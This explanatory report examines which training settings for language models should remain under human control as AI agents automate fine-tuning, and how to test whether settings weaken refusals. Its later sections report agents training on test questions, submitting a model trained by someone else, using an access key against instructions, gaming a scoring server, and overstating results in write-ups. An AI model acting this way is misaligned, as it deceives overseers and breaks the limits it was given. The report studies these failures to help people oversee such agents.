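# Which Training-Run Settings Should Stay Under Human Control

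## Training runs, their settings and what it means to delegate them

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted automatically during training. Engineers choose a body of text, a measure of error and a procedure for reducing that error, and a cluster of processors then runs the procedure for days or months. A setting is any choice, made by people or software before or during the run, that shapes the resulting model. Examples include the proportions of different kinds of text, the size of each adjustment, the behaviour that earns a reward and when training stops.

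Engineers used to pick most settings by experience and trial and error. Search software now does part of that work, and AI agents are taking over more. This is probably harmless for many settings. But a few affect whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests or reports honestly on its own work. A search that ranks runs by speed or test scores ignores these effects unless somebody has built them into the ranking. Anyone who runs or audits training therefore has to work out which settings a person should still decide.

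### Olmo 3 from raw text to release

Many developers publish a model's finished weights and little else. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 family: data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence, and the larger "Think" model, with 32 billion weights, is convenient to follow.

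In pretraining, the first stage, the model processed 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text. After each batch, a procedure called the optimiser adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. Each adjustment made the text in that batch more probable. The batch size was 8 million tokens. The learning rate, which scales every adjustment, rose to 6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. The team had planned one full pass over 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped early, so the learning rate ended a little above its target.

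Software chose much of the data mixture, meaning the sources and each one's share of the data. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, of 30 million weights each, on different mixtures. For each test task, they fitted an equation that predicts the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. People set limits on the search by letting no source repeat more than roughly four to seven times. When they searched for the best mix of programming languages, they held code at a quarter of the total and varied only the languages within that quarter.

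Two shorter stages complete the base model. The first, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The team ran it twice and averaged the two sets of weights. The second uses another 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. Those documents made up 34 per cent of the mixture because, in early trials, a 66 per cent share lowered scores on ordinary tasks by 2.5 points, while a 34 per cent share lowered them by only 0.8.

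Everything after that is post-training, in which the model learns from examples or rewards. In fine-tuning, it learns from example answers. This run used about 2.25 million, of which roughly 86,000 (under 4 per cent) came from collections about safety. The team made two passes, or epochs, over the examples and tried four learning rates side by side. They ranked the results on benchmarks, then tested the leading candidates with informal questions. The final fine-tuned version was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. A preference stage followed, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

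The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and the optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The settings include what the grader rewards, the number of answers per question, their maximum length, the number of steps and the KL penalty. This penalty, whose strength is called beta, penalises the model for giving outputs different probabilities from those given by a reference model, which is a fixed earlier copy. The team released the model after 750 steps, then let the best run continue for three more weeks, to 2,300 steps, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. They stopped there for lack of computing time, although performance had not levelled off.

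### One fine-tuning run, line by line

A developer who adapts an existing model faces a shorter list of settings. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) publish the settings of their own runs in *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for testing how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. One run trains Llama 2, Meta's chat model with 7 billion weights, on Alpaca, a public set of 50,098 instructions with answers.

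| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers | All original weights | Training leaves these numbers exactly as they were. |
| Adapter (LoRA) | On the query and value matrices | A small set of added weights sits beside two matrices in each attention layer, and only the added weights change. |
| Adapter rank | 8 | The rank caps how complicated the adapter's change can be; a higher rank means more trainable numbers. |
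| Adapter alpha | 4 | Alpha divided by rank scales the adapter's effect, here by one half. |
| Dropout | 0.1 | A random tenth of the adapter's inputs go to zero at each step, which discourages memorising. |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | This number scales every adjustment. |
| Schedule | Constant | The learning rate stays the same from the first step to the last. |
| Batch size | 64 | The optimiser averages over 64 examples before each adjustment. |
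| Epochs | 1 | The model goes through the data once. |
| Seed | Three different ones | A seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of examples; averaging over three shows how much luck contributes. |

The settings interact. With 50,098 examples, a batch size of 64 and one epoch, the optimiser makes about 783 adjustments. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Hossain and colleagues use 5,000 examples, batches of 5 and 50 epochs at half the peak learning rate, so the optimiser makes 50,000 adjustments. A reviewer who checks only the learning rate therefore finds out little about the run. Hossain and colleagues took most of these schedules from earlier papers, which makes results easier to compare but also means that a value can end up being used on a model very different from the one it was first chosen for.

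### Four properties that settings can change

Alignment, broadly defined, is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users legitimately want. This definition is too vague to test, but four narrower properties can be at least partly tested.

Refusal of harmful requests is the easiest to count. A tester gives the model a fixed set of such requests and reports the harmful-response rate, the share that the model answers harmfully according to a stated judge. The rate depends heavily on the judge. Hossain and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade answers from 1 to 5. They also run a cruder test that counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list. The list includes "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "As an", so a complete set of harmful instructions containing the words "As an alternative" counts as a refusal.

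Honesty is harder to define. A model is dishonest when its statement conflicts with information it had, such as when it reports "all tests pass" although its own log shows two failures. A model that gives a wrong date because its training text had the wrong date is inaccurate but not dishonest. Honesty also includes admitting uncertainty.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model rewrites the test file and leaves the program broken. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used fixed checking programs instead of a learned reward model to grade an open model from the chip maker AMD. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, they write that this avoids reward hacking on long reasoning, which seems too strong a claim. Persuasive prose cannot raise the score that such a program gives, but a program that counts satisfied constraints still gives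 full marks to a useless answer that satisfies them all.

The remaining property concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. People or monitoring software can read it for signs of trouble, provided that it is legible and reflects what actually produces the answer. Correct formatting doesn't guarantee either condition. Liu and colleagues rewarded only responses that contained a well-formed reasoning block, but they did not check whether the block's content affected the answer.

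### How a choice made for speed or accuracy reaches them

An optimiser computes each adjustment only from the loss or the reward. Refusals don't have a separate part of the network, so training on another task can affect them. If no training example involves a harmful request, the loss or reward does not penalise weaker refusals, and the optimiser will make a change that weakens them if it helps with the task. A higher learning rate or an extra epoch can move the model further from where earlier safety training left it, and only a test can show whether refusals have weakened.

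Liu and colleagues ran into a harmless version of this. They used reinforcement learning to reward their model for obeying checkable instructions, and its score on a test of instruction-following rose from 77.1 to 84.1, but its score on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 73.2 to 65.2. They noticed because they were measuring mathematics, and they designed a further training stage that kept most of the gain without the loss. None of the twelve benchmarks they report for the finished model measures safety, so a comparable drop in refusals would not have shown up in those results.

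Even a broad test of ability can miss such a drop. In their runs with ordinary adapters, Hossain and colleagues raised the portion of harmful training examples from zero to 30 per cent and held the other settings fixed. The share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from 13 per cent to over 62 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU, a standard exam in 57 subjects, stayed at about 46 per cent. An engineer or a search program comparing those models on MMLU would have rated them almost equal.

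The change can be for the better. Ettinger and colleagues present extending Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 as a way to improve performance, mainly in mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following. Over those extra steps, the model's score on its developers' safety tests also rose, from 68.8 to 83.6. This was one continued run with nothing to compare it against, so the extra steps may not account for the whole gain.

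### Four degrees of delegation

Delegating a setting means letting something other than a responsible person choose its value, and it can be done to different degrees. Grading automation is an old idea, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), named after the user's remaining role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can read the logs and press an off switch. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses four. All of these scales grade a whole system, but in training each setting needs its own grade, since a team can sensibly let software choose the batch size freely while giving it no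 control over the reward.

In the plainest case a person chooses, as the Olmo team did when they settled on two epochs of fine-tuning.

Alternatively, a tool proposes and a person approves. Ettinger and colleagues used a clustering program to group their benchmarks, then moved a few tasks by hand so that each group held tasks of one format. They plainly checked the program's output, but an approver may not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the approver's role. A person who receives forty proposed values a day, with no explanation of what each might change, will probably approve them without checking.

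A tool can also choose within limits that a person set, as with the Olmo 3 data mixture. Liu and colleagues gave language models a similar job. One model diagnosed the errors of the model in training, and a larger one turned the diagnoses into weighted search queries that retrieved mathematics and code examples from a large pool, within a fixed budget of 512,000 examples. Within such limits, the target score determines which value the tool chooses. When Ettinger and colleagues switched their target from question answering to mathematics or to coding, the same search produced different mixtures, so whoever picks the target indirectly chooses the mixture.

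At the far end, a tool chooses freely and people see the outcome. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places The AI Scientist, a system that plans and runs machine-learning experiments, at this end of its scale.

Library defaults, which the training library fills in when an engineer leaves a value out of a configuration, fit none of these descriptions well. The engineer did not choose the value, no search compared it with others, and the programmer who wrote it knew nothing about this model. The default is still a choice, but nobody on the project reviewed it.

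The KL penalty, for example, discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model, and a setting called beta controls its strength. The quick-start script in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the guide to an open-source tool for reinforcement learning, names a model, a reward function and a dataset but leaves out beta, which then defaults to zero and turns the penalty off. Hugging Face justifies this default by citing studies that found the penalty inessential for this kind of training, but its explanation does not cover refusals or honesty. With beta at zero, the software also runs faster and uses less memory because it loads no reference model, according to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*. EasyDeL, another training library, has a default of 0.04, and a worked example elsewhere in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 0.001. An engineer who changes libraries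 may therefore switch the penalty on or off without setting beta. Hugging Face's trainer logs the distance from the reference model only when beta is above zero, so an engineer who accepts the default also loses the measurement that would reveal drift.

Settings can also carry over from one stage to the next without being re-examined. Liu and colleagues' model sends each token through a few of its 64 "expert" sub-networks, and a balancing mechanism spreads the work evenly among them. The mechanism's strength suited pretraining and fine-tuning, but it was carried over to the preference stage, where the learning rate was more than a thousand times lower than in fine-tuning. With the mechanism still on, the first-choice expert changed for 54 per cent of tokens, against 5 per cent with it off. The model was less accurate after that stage than before it, which led the team to look for a cause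 and switch the balancing off.

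## What automated tools now decide, and how they have erred

Software chose training settings long before language models could write usable code. The older kind is called AutoML, short for automated machine learning, and its user must supply an objective and a search space. The objective is a number to raise or lower, such as the error on examples kept out of training. The search space lists the settings that may vary and the values each may take. In each trial, the software picks a combination of settings, trains a model with it and records the objective. When the trials or the money run out, the user takes the combination with the best result.

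Tuning programs differ mainly in how they pick the next trial. Grid search tries every combination on a fixed list, and random search picks combinations at random. Optuna, a popular open-source library, uses the results so far to estimate where good values lie. An engineer who needs a learning rate gives Optuna a range, such as 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and a function that trains a model and returns its error. Optuna then proposes values one at a time, mostly from the region where the error has been low.

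The Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates side by side, which was in effect a small grid search run by hand. Its search for a data mixture was actual AutoML, with the average predicted benchmark score as the objective.

Commercial fine-tuning services have chosen settings for customers without showing them an objective. In 2024, customers of OpenAI's service could leave the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning-rate multiplier on "auto", and the service would choose the values based partly on the size of the dataset.

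Engineers who choose settings by hand often have no more information than a search program uses. Lambert says in a lecture on evaluation that engineers use benchmark scores to make every training decision his course covers, from data mixtures to which checkpoint to release. But an engineer who also reads some of the model's answers may notice a problem that the program cannot detect.

### From a list of values to an agent that edits code

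AutoML can try only what its user put in the search space. A research agent, meaning a language model that plans, runs and judges training experiments with tools, has no predefined search space. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a small open-source project, is a simple example. The agent edits the training code, runs it and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved, discards it if not, and starts again. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) classes this as open-ended optimisation of a defined metric and counts it among the things AI can already do. A person still defines the metric, but the agent can change anything the code controls, including things that nobody on the project had thought of as settings.

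Pioneer Agent, from the company Fastino Labs, falls between the two approaches. It adapts small models to a single job, such as sorting messages by what the customer wants. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that searches for the training run with the highest validation score. The agent chooses the make-up of the data, base model, adapter rank, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and system prompt. It also chooses whether the example answers include reasoning, which larger model (if any) writes them, and how to evaluate the result. When the agent repairs a model already in use, the new model may get wrong at most two of the test examples that the old model got right.

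Every trial is a real training run, so the agent can't afford many bad ones. In some experiments it keeps a graph of all its attempts and chooses which to build on by a formula borrowed from game-playing programs:

UCT = (mean score of the attempts that grew out of this one) + c √(ln N / n)

N is the total number of attempts and n is how often the agent has returned to this one. The second term is large for attempts the agent has rarely returned to, and c shrinks over time, so the agent explores widely at first and later refines its best results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the agent began with a model of 3 billion weights that scored 5.3 per cent. The score rose to 61.3 per cent when the model learned the answer format, to 68.6 with example answers that included reasoning, and to 72.6 when the agent combined two lines of attempts, but the next five attempts all scored lower.

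Such a search is useful for setting the number of epochs, for example, because people tend to reuse a familiar number from one project to the next. Atreja and colleagues found that the best number depended on the task, and that examples with written-out reasoning needed more epochs than those with short answers. Their agent can also reduce the number when it detects that a model is memorising its examples.

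The limit on r is the nearest thing to a safety check in any of these search procedures, but it applies only to models already in use. It counts examples that the model previously handled correctly, so it protects refusals only if someone has included harmful requests among them. When Pioneer Agent builds a model from only a task description, it also assembles the validation set, so it chooses part of its own objective.

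### Ten hours, one processor and no instructions

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave command-line coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre processor. It supplied no training code, no data and no values for any setting.

The four base models had between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The seven benchmarks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), calling software functions correctly (BFCL), creative writing (Arena-Hard) and health advice (HealthBench). Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 pairs of model and benchmark. The agents could not train on the benchmark's test data, alter the evaluation code or submit a different model. Another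 language model checked for violations, and a run with a violation received the base model's score.

The overall score is an average that weights each benchmark in proportion to 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score is that of the versions the models' own developers post-trained. Benchmarks on which the developers' post-training gains little therefore count for more, and one point on AIME raises the overall score about as much as three points on BFCL.

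In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, averaged 23.2 per cent. The untrained base models averaged 7.5 and the official versions 51.1. The rise from 7.5 is less impressive than it looks, because base models often lose marks by answering in the wrong format. The base models scored 8.5 per cent on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing should yield 25. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the same models averaged 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent would reach around 30 by teaching only format and instruction-following.

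The agents sometimes beat the professionals on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89 per cent on BFCL, where Google's version scores 67. Another trained Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to 91, against 84 for the official model. Google and Hugging Face had to produce models that could chat, reason, write code and behave safely, whereas each agent only had to do well on one test. Nobody measured how the agents' models respond to harmful requests. The agents also started from base models with little or no safety training, so these runs can't show whether further training weakens a model's tendency to refuse. The resulting models may never have learned to refuse at all.

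In one run, an agent's training settings depended more on the time available than on any view of what suited the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma 3 4B to write Python functions. It began with about 203,000 examples, two epochs and a batch size of 4, but after nearly six hours the job timed out 38 per cent of the way through. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and the epochs to one, and doubled the batch size. After another repair, it made a last run with 30,000 examples and two epochs. The score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent, and the agent's use of the language model cost $4.62.

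Scores have risen since then. In the conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9 per cent. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list official results from a revised version of the benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.84 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 31.96. In their own runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, scored 36.36. They gave their agents extra written guidance and pre-downloaded datasets, but used a weaker processor. GPT-5.5 scored 27.80 in their runs and 27.23 in the official ones, so the difference in set-up probably doesn't explain much of DeepSeek's lead.

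Part of the explanation may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. The benchmark's rules allow distillation, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used it in 10 of its 28 runs, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. An agent that distils also decides which model the new one will imitate, a choice developers usually make with some care.

Models can be trained to get better at post-training other models. Gao and colleagues collected records of strong models doing this work, discarded the poor ones, and fine-tuned an open model with 35 billion weights on 324 sessions. Its score rose from 13.08 to 29.95, slightly above GPT-5.5's. A small company could run such a model on its own machines, so this kind of delegation will probably soon spread beyond the large laboratories.

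The leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers. Owen and Bye judged in October 2026 that AI was still far from automating AI research as a whole, though they called its progress exceptionally fast.

### Agents mostly repeat their habits

In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues let agents choose any training method, but every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning and with a reward for a correct final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. The agents differed more in which weights they trained. GPT-5.3 Codex used adapters almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two thirds of cases.

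Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 records of such runs to see whether agents ever reconsider their strategy, meaning the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of stages. They class everything else, including learning rates, data formatting and bug fixes, as execution. The strategy changed in 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1 per cent). Even on AIME, where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11 per cent of cases.

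The initial training strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code started by training all the weights 72 per cent of the time, while Codex CLI started with adapters or a similar method 90 per cent of the time. This difference held for all 28 pairs of model and benchmark. A team that picks one of these products for its price or convenience has therefore probably also chosen which weights to train, and may not realise it.

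Lim and colleagues also conclude that the agents execute reliably, but by their own count only 900 of the 1,338 runs ever started updating a model's weights. The conclusion does fit those 900 runs. They averaged more than five training experiments each, and the agents diagnosed and repaired many of their own failures.

To find out what was missing, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for its experiments, a library of training know-how and a second agent to comment on its checkpoints. It then closed an average of 75 per cent of the gap between the base model and the official one across three benchmarks, up from 49 per cent. The main agent adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 about strategy. In one case it wrote a script for reinforcement learning, as suggested, but never ran it.

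Lim and colleagues copied a run partway through and, in one copy, told the agent to switch strategy. Both copies had the same starting checkpoint and the same time left, and the instructed one scored higher on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. Reviewing the plan before training helped less, because the agent still stuck to one strategy, even though the review changed which one. These experiments were small and used one base model of 1.7 billion weights, but they suggest that a person's time is better spent on a few choices of method than on the numbers an agent already tunes well.

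### What the operators still fix

Restricting an agent's choices does not necessarily lower its score. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave the same kind of agent a set of procedures drawn from human experience. The agent must use a specified training program and train all the weights when it fine-tunes. It must do a small test run before a large one, evaluate through the benchmark's official route, and read 15 randomly chosen answers from each model. It may use reinforcement learning only when recent results support it, and must then write down what the reward is. After each round, it logs what it did, why, and the result.

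With GPT-5.4 as the agent, this raised the PostTrainBench average from 23.21 to 26.94. On the largest Qwen model, the full system scored 32.6, against 26.7 for the unassisted agent. When Yu and colleagues removed only the rules about training, the score fell to 20.2, well below the unassisted agent's score. Results for Gemma fell by a point, but overall the restrictions didn't hold the agent back much.

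Anthropic came to a different view of structure when it let agents loose on a research problem. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

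A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's errors did no lasting damage. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

The operators fixed the two models, the datasets and the score. They kept the correct labels on a separate server, which received the agents' predictions and returned only a PGR. The agents decided everything else, including how to weight or relabel the examples, which weights to train and for how long. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that prescribing a sequence of steps hurt progress badly, but giving each agent a different and fairly vague starting direction helped. Without one, the agents soon converged on similar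 ideas, much as Lim and colleagues' agents stuck with their first strategy.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of task. Yu and colleagues specified the engineering steps for a well-understood job, where most deviations are mistakes, while Anthropic had prescribed the order of thinking on an open problem.

A fourth system sets its fixed points elsewhere. In *ImproveAnyTask*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose the training method and data but keep hold of the split between validation and test examples. A fixed rule retains whichever model scores highest on validation. Before committing to a method, the agent can run a quick check on gradients, the directions in which training would push the weights. The check scores each candidate as

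S = cos(candidate, fix) + β × min(0, lowest cos(candidate, keep))

A cosine is 1 when two directions agree and −1 when they are opposite. The "fix" direction would correct the model's current errors, and each "keep" direction would preserve something it already does well. A method scores badly if it moves the model against any of these directions. Across 13 tasks, the whole system improved a base model by an average of 17.45 points within 24 hours.

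The table sets out who decides what in the four systems that have the most in common.

| Setting | PostTrainBench | AutoTrainess | Pioneer Agent | ImproveAnyTask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Operators | Operators | Agent, from a few supported families, for a new model | Operators |
| Training data | Agent, but no test data | Agent, after required checks | Agent, within target shares for each kind of example | Agent |
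| Training method | Agent | Agent, within one training program | Agent chooses the answer format and any teacher model | Agent |
| Weights that may change | Agent | Operators require all of them in fine-tuning | Operators require an adapter for text generators; agent sets its rank | Agent, following the chosen method |
| Learning rate, batch size, epochs | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent; the gradient check can call for a lower learning rate |
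| Score to raise | Operators | Operators | Operators describe the task; agent builds the validation set for a new model | Operators |
| Model kept at the end | Agent | Agent | Highest validation score, with a limit on regressions for models in use | Highest validation score |

None of these four makes the score for other work depend on passing a test of refusals, honesty or readable reasoning. The judge in PostTrainBench checks whether the agent followed the rules, not how the trained model behaves. The benchmark's health questions come closest to a safety test, but Rank and colleagues selected ones with at most two negative criteria, which are criteria that deduct points. Yao and colleagues' 13 tasks include no safety test. Their gradient check could in principle protect refusals if someone supplied a "keep" direction computed from refused requests. Currently, the agent decides what to protect,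 and it picks from the categories of the task it is trying to improve.

Safety tasks make up 14.6 per cent of the 281 exercises on which Gao and colleagues' agents practised, or about 41, and each has a safety dataset as its target. An agent practising on mathematics has no safety dataset with which to check how the training affected refusals. The agents in an August study by Anthropic (2026) also lack a separate safety dataset, although their objective is alignment itself, since they train models to do better on benchmarks of alignment failures.

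### How the agents have gone wrong

The most common error in PostTrainBench was training on the test questions. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the code and data of a later group of runs, and it flagged five agents a total of 23 times. Some had loaded the benchmark's questions directly and trained on them repeatedly. Others copied questions into data they labelled synthetic, or studied which test questions the model failed and wrote training examples to match.

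Some of this was unintentional. The public copy of BFCL stores its evaluation questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly treated them as training data. One widely used set of programming examples contains problems derived from the HumanEval benchmark, so an agent can contaminate a run with it without knowing. In other cases the agent's own code comments identified the material as test questions, and once an agent altered the copied problems in a way that made them harder to recognise. The effect on the score is the same in every case, and an auditor who sees only the score can't tell a better model from one that has memorised the answers.

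Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. That may be right, but the evidence is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6 per cent, and no flags. The problem also shows little sign of fading in newer models. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 but used the older Opus 4.6 for their experiments, because the newer models gave erratic results or trained on test data.

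Submitting a model that someone else had trained was rarer. After several failed attempts to fine-tune a Qwen base model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version trained by Qwen's developers and explained why in a note in its script. Claude did something similar in an early trial with simpler instructions. This is worse for an auditor than a bad setting, because the record of such a run would list a dataset, a learning rate and a number of epochs that had nothing to do with the submitted model.

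An agent's misuse of an access key is perhaps more instructive. Some benchmarks need paid access to an OpenAI model for marking, so Rank and colleagues gave the agents a key and told them to use it only for that. Two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted the rule and changed its plans to comply. After hours of failed training, at about the seventh hour, it used the key to generate training data without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see. If so, the agent didn't decide to break the rule, because it no longer had access to it. Long training jobs are especially prone to this, and a written instruction is a weak control over an agent that holds a working key.

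Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents cheated more subtly, by getting a high PGR without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore the weak teacher. On programming, where the task was to predict whether code worked, another agent ran the code against tests and read off the result. Wen and colleagues also describe agents that exploited the scoring server to pick lucky random seeds.

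They had tried to prevent this by removing the labels from the agents' reach, balancing the data to hide obvious patterns and drawing the programming answers from many different models. An agent still learned to group those answers by the model that had written them, and to work out which groups were more often right. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and found the same tricks. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97, which came from a dataset of chat preferences that was harder to game.

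The legitimate methods also did not transfer reliably. The best had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but the second best made performance on programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied it poorly. Even so, when an agent has tuned a setting on a small model with one dataset, we can only guess whether it will work on another model until someone tests it there.

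Agents have also misreported what they did. Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, describe InnovationEval, a test that asked two models to invent a post-training technique. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The test compared their techniques with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of that method's improvement on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after accounting for how much it slowed training, while Fable 5's achieved none.

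Both models claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training jobs. Results vary by chance, so the best of many reruns looks like an improvement. Their transcripts show that they understood this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

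The write-ups made the methods sound newer than they were by describing at length mechanisms that did very little and barely mentioning the earlier work behind the methods. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score in the test by partly rebuilding the published method, which it had evidently memorised, but its write-up never named the method. Owen and Bye learned of the borrowing because Astra had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation while it worked.

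## Testing whether a setting changes a model's alignment

An agent that tunes a model for a task score gets no signal when refusals weaken, so someone has to test for that separately. They can run a controlled experiment in which they train models that differ in one setting, give them all the same harmful requests, and compare their harmful-response rates. The rate also depends on the seed, the choice of requests, the judge, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. (At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token.) The following procedure separates the effect of the setting from the effects of these other factors.

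1. Write down the two values to compare and the smallest change in the harmful-response rate that would matter.
2. Train both versions from the same starting model with every other setting fixed, using several seeds for each.
3. From each run, take a checkpoint that reaches an agreed score on the task.
4. Put at least two sets of harmful requests to every checkpoint, at the temperature users will have.
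5. Have at least two judges label the answers, and read a sample by hand.
6. Compare the average difference between the versions with the spread between seeds.

### One change at a time

Varying one thing at a time is old advice, but it is easy to break by accident. If two datasets differ in size while the batch size and number of epochs stay the same, the model trained on the larger dataset gets more updates, and weaker refusals could come from the content or from the extra training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, therefore cut Alpaca to 14,624 examples to match the size of Dolly, a similar set of instructions with answers.

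Published studies often don't follow this advice. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares the original experiments behind SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known methods for preserving refusals during fine-tuning. The experiments differed in the layers trained, the adapter rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge, so their results don't show which method works better.

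The right baseline for testing a setting is a model fine-tuned with the old value, rather than the model before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may itself make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a model with 9 billion weights on subtly harmful medical advice, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87 to 62 per cent. A copy fine-tuned on correct answers to the same 6,000 questions refused 79 per cent, so the harmful content may account for only about 16 of the 25 points. However, Kaplan tested refusals with just 35 requests, and the drop from 87 to 79 is within the noise.

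Fraser and colleagues isolated a cause in a similar way. They kept the questions and the training procedure but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. Most of the harm apparently came from content that was new to the model, and little from the fine-tuning process itself.

### Several seeds for each version

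Fraser and colleagues repeated every fine-tuning run with five different seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave them 150 checkpoints of two small models. They tested each checkpoint on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed raised the share of requests a model fulfilled from 73 to 82 per cent. An engineer who trained one model with each of two settings could therefore see a nine-point gap even if the setting had no effect. Fine-tuning on the original answers made the models more harmful with every seed, so a large effect can be detected despite this much noise.

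Other results also depend on the seed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, to look for emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after training on narrow bad examples. Two models became misaligned with both seeds and three with only one, so a single run of any of those three could have supported either conclusion. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports harmful-response rates over several training seeds, with spreads between 2.4 and 7.0 points.

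Kaplan's repeat runs, by contrast, agreed closely. Two models he trained entirely on harmful advice, with different seeds, shifted by 12.1 and 12.4 points on his main measure. Seed variation is therefore worth measuring for each kind of run, since a figure from another project may be far too large or too small.

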